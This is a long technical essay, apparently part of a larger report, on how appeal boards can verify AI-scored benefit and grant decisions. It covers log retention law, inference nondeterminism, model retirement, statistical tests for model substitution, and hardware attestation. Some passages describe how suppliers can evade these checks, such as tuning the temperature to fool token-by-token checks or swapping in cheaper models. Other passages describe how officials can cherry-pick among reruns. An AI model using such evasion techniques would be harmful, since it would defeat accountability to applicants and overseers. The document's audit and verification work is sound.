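In Certificate Transparency, anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later demand proof that the log contains the matching entry. If the operator can't supply it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. The receipt would give the applicant the same power. Without one, if the agency loses her submission or holds a different version, she has only her word. The receipt would also protect the agency from an applicant who improves her proposal after the refusal and claims she sent the improved version.

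A receipt from the day of submission covers only the start of the process. The agency could include a second receipt in the decision letter, with a cryptographic commitment to the finished case record. This would expose any later change to the applicant's marks or the officer's notes.

### What European law requires

The main European rules on these records are in the AI Act of 2024, which puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12* page) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article lists minimum contents, including the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for benefits systems. A developer of a benefits system could therefore comply with a log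 that leaves out most of the items in the table above, as long as the log suits the purpose of monitoring.

Providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) puts this duty on providers, and Article 26 puts it on deployers. When a supplier runs the model, some of the evidence may be on the supplier's computers. Article 26 doesn't require the agency to keep logs it doesn't control, so the agency should get them through its contract with the supplier.

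The Act covers systems that evaluate whether "natural persons" are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services (as reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists examples including a system that only recommends a decision on unemployment benefit to a case handler, and one that sets priorities for home-care hours. A European counterpart of the Arkansas formula would probably be covered if it counted as AI. Systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement are not covered. The invented grant agency's system is probably not covered either, because a research grant is hard to describe as essential public assistance and many applicants are universities rather than natural persons.

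The European Commission also exempts some supporting tools, such as software that translates benefit applications, reasoning that translation doesn't decide eligibility. This exemption is a weakness when checking a case, because a faulty translation changes the text that officials or another model then assess. The examples come from draft guidelines, which the Commission says it may update.

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this group of systems. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs software in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years without a duty under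 the Act to keep logs. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a new rubric or model release counts as a significant design change.

### American records rules

American federal agencies must follow general records rules that predate AI. The National Archives' memo *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how these rules apply to AI. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) gives the memo's date as 21 August 2026. Using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an output is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision or saving it in an agency system for official use. The applicant's score of 61 would almost certainly be a record.

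The outputs of discarded runs might not count as records. The National Archives says that query results an agency doesn't act on are likely not records, and agencies can dispose of non-records without an approved schedule. If an official ran an application five times and used one score, he could argue that the other four outputs were never records, even though they are the evidence that he chose among them.

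The memo also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one that they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might put the four marks in this category and delete them once it has written the decision letter. There is a good argument against doing so, because the memo also requires agencies' retention policies to protect the legal rights of people affected. But it leaves the classification mainly to each agency. The memo doesn't treat commercial models such as ChatGPT as records, so these rules don't require an agency to preserve the model itself.

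A US Army memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), requires system owners to retain all user interactions, including prompts and generated content, as official records. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* instead tells agencies to decide which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep according to risk. Refusing a grant or benefit should count as high risk, since the person refused may appeal.

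### When the record expires first

An agency that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum may delete one before an appeal board requests it, because the six months start when the model scores the application, while the 30 days to appeal start when the agency refuses it. Suppose the model scores an application in May and the agency refuses it in September. The applicant appeals in October, within her 30 days, and the board first asks the agency for a written reply. The agency deletes the log in November, and the board requests it in December.

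Under real legal deadlines too, a challenge can arrive after a log kept for six months has been deleted. In England, a claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months of the decision, so if the decision came four months after the assessment, the six months could end before the claim reached the court. An American whose disability claim fails has 60 days to appeal at each stage and may wait many months for a hearing. The general time limit for suing the US federal government is six years. In Arkansas, the seven recipients sued a year after the cuts in home care began, so under a six-month rule the state could have deleted the logs of the first assessments half a year before the lawsuit.

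The amended AI Act gives the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces part of the Act, five years to act against an infringement, while the minimum retention period for logs is still six months. The Office can order a company or agency within its remit to retain data, but this helps only if the Office suspects something before the data is deleted.

Six months is only a minimum, and the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. For a system that helps decide on benefits, that purpose arguably includes defending the decisions on appeal. A sensible rule would count the period from the day the applicant receives her decision to the last date for any appeal or court case, and would stop all deletion once she complains.

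### The case for deletion

However, the EU's data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where that law provides otherwise. This is a serious concern for benefits because a case record may contain diagnoses, debts and family conflicts. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could expose vulnerable people if they leak, and that police or surveillance agencies may take an interest in them.

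The agency can avoid some of this conflict by keeping cryptographic commitments to the data instead of the data itself. *Mandato* does this for sensitive values in its log, so they can be disclosed and checked later without the operator storing them all. But this works only if somebody still has the original data. The applicant has her proposal, but the marks, the prompt and the officer's notes may exist only at the agency. The agency could give her an encrypted copy of these that only the appeal board can open.

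An agency can delete case records even if its log is append-only, as long as the log contains only commitments. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the case record and the random number r used in its commitment. The commitment left in the log then reveals nothing about the applicant, and the proofs for everyone else's records still work.

Early deletion mostly harms the person privacy law is meant to protect, and the EU's right to erasure exempts data needed for a legal claim. The agency should therefore keep the full record until the deadlines for appeals and court cases have passed, restrict who can open it, and log each time someone does.

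## Running the assessment again

The most direct way to test the applicant's suspicion is to rerun her stored proposal through the declared configuration and see whether it scores 61. How much the board can learn from this depends on the kind of software that produced the score.

### A calculation that must come out the same

Suppose a benefits office pays housing support equal to a claimant's rent minus 30 percent of her income. With a rent of 900 and an income of 1,500, she should get 450, and every run of the program will give 450. If her letter lists an award of 420, that single mismatch shows that the program, the input or the record differed from what the office declared. The amount may also help locate the fault. A rate of 32 percent gives exactly 420, so if that was last year's rate, the board can check whether the program still used it.

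The board first has to rule out innocent reasons for a different result. A program that uses today's date may treat the claimant as a pensioner because she has had a birthday since the decision, and a program that looks up benefit rates will find the new ones. The re-run should therefore use the original date and the tables in force at the time. The board should also work out the result from the published rule instead of relying on the office's code. In Arkansas, running the vendor's program again would have produced the same wrong home-care hours.

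### Why a language model may answer differently

A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choices. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable next token (a word or fragment of a word), but the same input still often gives different text because of the way computers round numbers.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 in different orders. If it starts with 1,000, adding the first 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but they also round, so their sums depend on the order of the additions too.

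*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, attributes the change in order to the number of requests the server processes together. Many people had blamed the chip's thousands of parallel calculations, which might finish in a different order each time, but the company's researchers found that the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the chip divides up its sums differently for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 50. The applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the agency sent her proposal, even though no text passes from one request to another.

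The researchers then measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

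A small difference like this can spread, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from a busy server with answers to the same requests processed one at a time. The paired answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common. If a model comments on a grant proposal before marking it, one changed word in the first comment could lead to a different mark.

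### Forcing the runs to agree

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the chip adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement.

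Two widely used free programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of a single test in normal mode, and one output in every test in the new mode. But Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing the new mode slowed every other request in its batch, and total speed fell by 56 percent. Their system writes the text at full speed, checks it in fixed-size blocks and rewrites whatever fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to give the chip a batch of repeatable shape.

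The new modes are also less consistent than they first looked. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and required them to match to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. Different raw scores can lead to different text, though they don't always. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a computer-checked proof that other requests cannot affect an answer, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the ordinary modes.

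A grant agency can use the simpler method of processing one application at a time and clearing the software's stored intermediate results in between. If each application takes a minute, one machine can process all 4,000 in under three days, although this method is far too slow for a commercial service. The agency must still use the same type of chip and software version for the re-run, because changing either can alter the order of the arithmetic.

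An agency that rents a model from a supplier who controls the settings can't do any of this. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, but *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". Users on OpenAI's forum have since reported, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the company was phasing the seed out. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, according to its *Model deprecations*, so an agency using that version can't declare a temperature of zero or check that it was used.

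### When the supplier has retired the model

By the time of an appeal, the declared model may no longer exist as a product. Suppliers' current terms are short compared with the two years that the applicant waits for her hearing:

| Supplier | Minimum notice of retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, retired on 5 August 2026 |
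| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, dated August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | 60 days; general models normally retire 18 months after launch | Two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, retired on 31 March 2026 |

Some models stay available longer. OpenAI is keeping the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until January 2027. But an agency could use that version for an appeal two years after scoring only if it scored the applications within about five months of the release. Microsoft's government customers get even less time, because Microsoft counts the 18 months from a model's commercial launch, and models reach its government service later.

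The model can also change in the middle of a grant round, because Microsoft automatically moves many customers to a replacement when it retires a version. In March 2026 it replaced the older of the two GPT-4o versions with GPT-5.1 for commercial customers and GPT-4.1 for government ones. An agency that ignored the notices could have scored half of its applications with one model and half with another, without anyone changing its software. Commercial customers can set the service to stop at retirement instead of switching. A public agency should always choose this setting, because an interruption is less serious than an unnoticed switch that breaks the declared procedure.

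Running the proposal on the replacement model proves nothing about version 6 or version 7 of the rubric, because a new model would probably give a different score under either. The old model's parameters may still exist. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the company's promise to preserve them. The company hopes to make old models publicly available again, but an appeal board can't use them until then. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown. An agency that needs this access should arrange it before the round starts, while it still has some bargaining power.

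The safest choice is a model whose developer publishes the parameters. The agency can then keep its own copy, whose hash the manifest already contains. A model with 235 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 470 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. The agency also needs access to suitable chips, which cost much more than the disk.

### Changes that nobody announces

A supplier can also alter a model without retiring it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested a single token and the log probabilities, numbers that show how probable each candidate token was. They found signs of 2.2 changes per model per year at Fireworks, for example, and 0.8 at Chutes. A new model, new chips or new software can cause such a change. The method costs about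 14 cents per model per year, but only 23 percent of the services on a large marketplace return log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that at a temperature near zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then mostly gives one of them. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them.

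Both methods need a baseline, which the agency has to collect before it scores the first application. It could do this when it signs the manifest, then repeat the test every morning of the round. Daily testing would also catch honest mistakes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recall that faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

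### Testing which model a service runs

A baseline can show that a model has changed but not that it was the declared model to begin with. For that, a checker needs something to compare it with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a standard problem in statistics, in which one has two piles of samples and asks whether they came from the same source. Their test works as follows:

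1. The checker sends the service 25 prompts, ten times each, and collects 250 answers.
2. The checker collects 250 answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model.
3. A program compares answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The average count is their similarity, S.
4. The program computes the distance between the piles:

D = S(service, service) + S(trusted, trusted) − 2 × S(service, trusted)

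If both piles come from the same model, answers are as similar across the piles as within them, and D is close to zero. To find how large D gets by chance, the program can shuffle the 500 answers into two new piles, compute D again, and repeat this many times. The service fails if the real D is larger than 99 percent of the shuffled ones. With this threshold, an honest service has a 1 percent risk of failing.

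With a 5 percent risk of false alarms, the test typically detected 77 percent of services that had compressed the model to save money or altered its word choices to add a hidden watermark. When services substituted a different model, it detected every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of swaps within the Llama family. The test requires a trusted copy of the declared model but no cooperation from the supplier.

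In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and eleven failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. If all 31 had served the models correctly, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced fewer than one failure on average, so chance can't explain the result. But a failure didn't prove that the supplier had swapped the model. Compression or faulty settings could also cause it, although the output of some services differed from the real model's as much as an entirely different model's would have.

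Later research found clearer deception among resellers of model access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small free model, and calls this pattern discount substitution. A national agency would probably buy from the developer or a large cloud company, where such fraud is less likely, but it should still find out whether its contractor buys from a cheaper reseller.

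Honest suppliers make these tests harder to interpret because they choose their own temperature, hidden instructions and software, often without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* points out that a checker who compares a service with one set-up may mistake such choices for a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured this problem for a test that sees only text. The test flagged 78 percent of real substitutions and only 8 percent of cases where the same model ran at a slightly different temperature, but 61 percent of cases where the same model ran with a different amount of reasoning. Published false-alarm rates may not cover such differences. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, counts false alarms only for services that run the claimed model in the reference configuration. A declaration that fixes the settings helps because any difference then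 breaks the declared procedure, whatever its cause.

Timing is the larger problem for an appeal, because all these tests examine the service on the day of the test, but the applicant wants to know what it ran in May two years ago. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually have to check afterwards, without control over the prompts or the logs. The agency should therefore have someone run the tests during the round and keep the answers.

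### Checking a stored answer token by token

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a stored answer without having the model write it again. It feeds the model the prompt and the stored answer together, then compares the token at each position with the one the model would have chosen there. Because the model always continues from the stored text, an early difference can't affect the rest of the comparison.

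Chance is no obstacle if the agency recorded the seed. Common software chooses a token by giving each candidate a score, adding a random number and taking the highest total. The seed determines all the random numbers, so the checker can recreate them. The deviation at each position is then:

deviation = highest total − total of the stored token

Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "strong", 7.30 for "solid" and 4.10 for "weak". The deviation is zero if the stored answer has "strong", 0.01 if it has "solid" and 3.21 if it has "weak". Rounding could explain a deviation of 0.01, but could hardly explain one of 3.21. The checker averages the deviations over the whole text and compares the average with results from honest runs on various machines.

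In runs that followed the declared procedure, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about the length of a few paragraphs of comments. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, results varied enough between machines following the declared procedure to hide a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, until the researchers used the same type of chip for the check as for the original run.

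The checker needs the model's parameters, the full prompt, the settings and the seed. Without the seed, the checker can often use a simpler measure of how surprising the text is, but detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a supplier can also fool this measure by adjusting the temperature. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method that works without the seed. It compares each answer with what a local copy of the model would write, typically 100 times per prompt. This can establish only that the answers are typical of the model, whereas a shared seed leaves the supplier almost no choice of words.

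A second version of DiFR compares the model's internal calculations and can detect heavy compression from two tokens. But the supplier has to save a small fingerprint of those calculations during the original run, and the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model generated the text. Someone could write any text, pass it through the right model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

| Method | What the checker needs | Can it examine an old case? |
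|---|---|---|
| Comparing two piles of answers, by Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers and a trusted copy of the model | Only if someone kept suitable answers |
| Tracking log probabilities, by Chauvin and colleagues | A baseline and a service that returns log probabilities | No, but it can show a change during the round |
| Near-tied prompts, by Chauvin and colleagues | A baseline and a temperature near zero | No, but it can show a change during the round |
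| Token-by-token check, by Karvonen and colleagues | The parameters, prompt, settings, seed and stored answer | Yes |

The token-by-token check is a better test of the applicant's case than running her proposal again. The board could check her stored comments and marks twice, once with version 6 in the prompt and once with version 7. If the text fits version 6 closely and departs from version 7 at dozens of tokens, the agency would have to explain the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues tested changes to the model and its settings but not to the prompt, so someone would have to try this on known cases first. The check would also miss a fault outside the model, such as software that combined the right marks using the old weights.

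### What one mismatched score shows

Suppose the agency didn't record the seed, and the board can only run the proposal again. Scores vary between runs, and the board needs to know by how much. Take an application that averages 63 under version 7, with a standard deviation of 4 points. It reaches the pass mark of 65 in about 30 percent of runs. Two honest runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, or the other way round:

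0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So in 42 percent of cases a re-run would contradict the original decision even though the agency had done nothing wrong. With this much variation, two runs of the same procedure would differ by 6 points or more, as 61 and 67 do, almost 30 percent of the time. If the agency had declared five runs per application and used the average, as Sandström and Thelwall did, that figure would fall to about 2 percent. Averaging makes a re-run more informative, but it takes five times as much computing.

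A board that can run the model should therefore run it many times under both rubrics. Suppose it runs the applicant's proposal 300 times with each version, and her score of 61 comes up 30 times under version 6, the old rubric, and 5 times under version 7. Her score is then six times as likely under the old rubric. This alone doesn't show that the agency probably used the old rubric, because the board also has to consider how common such mistakes are.

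Suppose agencies use the wrong rubric in 1 percent of cases. Among 10,000 applicants like her, 100 would have been scored with version 6, and 10 of them would have received a 61. The other 9,900 would have been scored with version 7, and 165 of them would have received a 61. So of the 175 people with her score, only 10, or about 6 percent, would have been scored with the wrong rubric. This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is shorter to work through in odds. The odds that an agency used the wrong rubric start at 1 to 99, and a score of 61 is 6 times as likely under version 6 as under version 7, so the odds become 6 to 99.

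The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the agency had already admitted to using the old file for one application in five, the same score would raise the suspicion from 20 to 60 percent. The factor of six is also uncertain, because it rests on only five runs. If there had been three such runs, the factor would have been 10, and with nine it would have been about 3.

How this case reached the board also matters, because people complain about scores that surprise them. If each of the 4,000 applicants had the same 5-in-300 chance of an equally surprising score, a properly run model would give such scores to about 67 of them, and some of those applicants would appeal.

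For a fixed calculation, or a model that the agency ran in a tested deterministic mode on the same equipment, a single mismatch shows that something differed, and the board can reasonably demand an explanation. For a model that involves chance, a single mismatch justifies more runs and a look at the case record, but not a finding that the agency used the wrong rubric. Who must prove what at that point is a legal matter.

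A matching score is weak evidence that the agency used version 7, because many configurations could produce a 61. But if a deterministic re-run reproduces three paragraphs of comments word for word, another rubric is very unlikely to have produced them. The full text can also be strong evidence against the agency. If the text of her assessment were 1,000 times as likely under version 6 as under version 7, a 1 percent probability that the agency used version 6 would rise to 91 percent.

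### Pooling many cases

An auditor who can re-run many applications may find a fault that can't be detected in any single one. Suppose version 6 lowers the scores of people with short track records by 3 points on average. In a single case, ordinary variation would hide the difference. But if the auditor picks 200 such applicants at random, runs each proposal once under version 7 and averages the differences from the original scores, most of the variation cancels out. With a standard deviation of 4 points per run, the average would typically be off by about 0.4 points, so a 3-point shift would be easy to detect.

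The choice of group matters because Version 6 raises the scores of people with long track records, and an average over all applicants might not show that shift. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough groups will eventually find an odd result by chance.

Bayes' rule shows the same gain. If an official loaded the wrong file for the whole round, every case is evidence about the same error, so the auditor can multiply the factors. Three cases that are each six times as likely under version 6 give a factor of 216, which raises a suspicion of 1 percent to 69 percent. Five such cases raise it to 99 percent. This works only if the auditor draws the cases at random and includes those that count against the suspicion. It doesn't work for five applicants who found each other through their complaints, since a round of 4,000 run with the right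 file would also produce five people with surprising scores.

Pooling works badly for rare faults. If the agency used version 6 for only 40 of the 4,000 applications, a random sample of 200 would contain about two of them, too few to noticeably change the average. The token-by-token check could do better because the auditor can apply it to every stored answer, and the model takes much less time to read a finished text than to write one. Suppose the check caught all 40 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It would flag about 80 cases, half of them wrongly. The auditor would then have to review about 80 files by hand instead of 4,000.

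## Evidence from secure hardware

An appeal board that re-runs an assessment has to trust the agency's record of what it ran, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. Some chips can produce evidence during the original run. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs in it. Through a process called remote attestation, the chip can sign a statement about which software it loaded there, and someone elsewhere can check that statement.

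Cloud companies sell this hardware mainly for privacy, for example to customers who want to process medical records on rented computers. But if such a machine had scored the grant applicant's proposal and signed a statement of what it loaded, the board could also check whether that included version 6 of the rubric.

### How remote attestation works

*RFC 9334*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three roles: the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier that checks it, and the party that relies on the result. In the invented case, these would be the computer that runs the model, an independent checking service and the appeal board.

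1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, fuses the key into the hardware and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
2. When the machine starts, a small built-in program hashes the next program before handing over control to it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that runs the model.
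3. The verifier sends the machine a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with this number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, compares the hashes with an approved list (here the agency's reference manifest), and checks that the number is the one it sent.

In step 2, the machine records the program's hash before running it, so a tampered program cannot falsify its own identity.

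Chips often combine the separate hashes into one value, called the measurement. With h for the hash of each component, the calculation might be:

M1 = H(0, h_software)

M2 = H(M1, h_model)

M3 = H(M2, h_rubric)

M4 = H(M3, h_prompt)

Software can add to this value but can't set it back without restarting the protected area. If someone loads version 6 of the rubric instead of version 7, M3 changes, and so does the final measurement M4. To find out what went wrong, the board can calculate what M4 would have been with version 6 in the chain. If the result matches the signed value, the board knows that the machine loaded version 6.

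The random number prevents the agency from reusing an old statement. Without it, the agency could load the approved files on Monday, save the signed statement, load version 6 on Tuesday and send the verifier Monday's statement. A date inside the statement doesn't always prevent this. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the untrusted part of the machine.

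Someone independent has to send the machine a random number as a challenge during the grant round and keep the response, because an appeal board can't run this check two years later. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so the verifier should send a new challenge whenever the machine restarts. The rubric also has to be among the files that the machine measures. If the approved software reads the rubric from an unmeasured folder, the measurement will be the same for version 6 and version 7.

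### Bicakci's design for grant evaluation

Bicakci's April 2026 design uses five layers to apply this method to grant applications. The first layer runs on ordinary computers and hashes the applicant's file as uploaded, removes hidden content, and hashes the cleaned text. Both hashes go into a log.

In the second layer, the machine starts the protected area and measures the software, the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the settings that matter for security. An independent verifier compares the measurement with the reference manifest.

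The third layer is the assessment. The cleaned text enters the protected area, where the software checks the text's hash against the log. The software then joins the prompt, rubric and text, hashes the combined input, runs the model and hashes the output.

Before the result leaves the protected area, the fourth layer assembles the attested evaluation bundle. The bundle contains the output, the measurement, the attestation report, a timestamp from an outside authority, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the complete input and the output. The software signs the bundle with a key it created inside the protected area at start-up. The attestation report certifies this key, so the signature ties the score to a particular start-up of a particular machine.

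The fifth layer stores the bundle in a public log built as a Merkle tree.

Bicakci reports no deployment or measurements, but Jin, Duan and colleagues have tested the central mechanism for a different purpose. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), they used Amazon's secure hardware to prove that a chatbot had run its safety filter. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the chatbot's answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. Producing a statement took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. At that rate, an agency could produce 4,000 statements in under seven minutes.

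### The five checks in the applicant's case

Bicakci lists five checks that anyone with the bundle, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can perform. If all five succeed, the board learns the following:

| Check | What it tells the board |
|---|---|
| The attestation signature leads back to the chip maker | A genuine chip vouched for what it had loaded |
| The measurement matches the reference manifest | The machine had loaded the approved model, version 7 of the rubric and the approved prompt |
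| The output matches its hash | Nobody changed the marks or comments afterwards |
| The hash of the original file matches the agency's copy | The bundle belongs to the proposal in the agency's files |
| The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute | The agency didn't create the bundle in response to her complaint |

If the second check fails and the calculation with version 6 reproduces the signed measurement, her suspicion was right. If the check succeeds and her marks add up to 61 under version 7, she was probably wrong about the rubric.

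If the check succeeds but her marks add up to 67, the error is in the software that calculated the total. Bicakci's model produces a mark for each criterion, and the paper doesn't say where the agency adds them up. The agency should do this inside the protected area, with software that the chip has measured.

The fourth check does not rule out that the agency replaced the file in its own system before the assessment, so the board should compare the hash with the one in the applicant's signed receipt.

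The applicant could perform all five checks herself without seeing the rubric. If the public manifest contains a commitment to the rubric, the machine should recompute that commitment from the rubric file and the random number r, then measure it, so that she only has to compare values.

### What it costs to run a model this way

Bicakci's design draws on a system that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built in *Attestable Audits*. The system lets an auditor test a supplier's secret model with secret questions when neither trusts the other. The protected area creates an encryption key and proves with an attestation that the key is its own. The supplier encrypts the model with this key, and the auditor encrypts the test with it. The software decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and publishes a signed result with hashes of the model and the test. When a member of the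 public later uses the model, the machine checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on Amazon's secure hardware, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. The hardware had little memory and no graphics chip, the kind of processor that normally runs language models, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

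The prototype was also slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on a similar processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected processor. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens of marks and comments for each of 4,000 applications would take 25 days, compared with five and a half hours on the graphics chip.

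Newer graphics chips have their own protected areas, and the loss of speed from using them has fallen to a few percent in good conditions. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and of 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They tested models with up to 397 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's own tests with a model of that size show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Yin and Wang (2026), however, found losses of 13 to 27 percent on chips of the same generation in *The Serialized Bridge*.

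All of these researchers except Chrapek and colleagues work for companies that sell secure hardware or services based on it. But the differences between their results have a plausible technical explanation. Calculations inside the graphics chip run at almost full speed, and the delay comes from encrypted traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the chip took about 12 microseconds longer. Common software sends well over a hundred instructions for each token, and grouping them removes most of the delay.

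A grant agency could tolerate even the largest of these slowdowns. If an application normally takes a minute, a 40 percent loss of speed would extend the round on one machine from under three days to less than five. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss of speed in their best configuration when the machine handled one request at a time, which also makes re-runs more reliable. They didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, or test whether the protection works.

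### When an official runs the model ten times

A valid bundle proves that one approved run took place, but there may have been others. Suppose an application passes in 90 percent of runs. If an official runs it ten times, the chance of at least one failing score is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

In ten runs, he has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one refusal of a proposal that passes 90 percent of the time, and in 20 runs the chance is 88 percent. He can help a friend in the same way, since a proposal that passes only 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

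This could also explain the applicant's score. If her proposal averages 67 under version 7, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of ten scores will be about 61 on average. Each of the ten runs would produce a valid bundle, and the official would show the board only one of them.

Researchers who choose which experiments to publish create the same problem. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose that an outside service register every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The signed record would show how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of AI-written software, similarly keeps dated records of three abandoned attempts that preceded the one it reports, on the grounds that a trail containing only successes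 is evidence of selective recording.

If runs are registered only when they end, someone could keep one off the record by switching off the machine first. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which tests the reliability of language models, adds a log entry before and after each request. An interrupted series can continue only if the log so far matches the beginning of a plan that the researchers fixed in advance. The grant agency's plan would simply list each application once.

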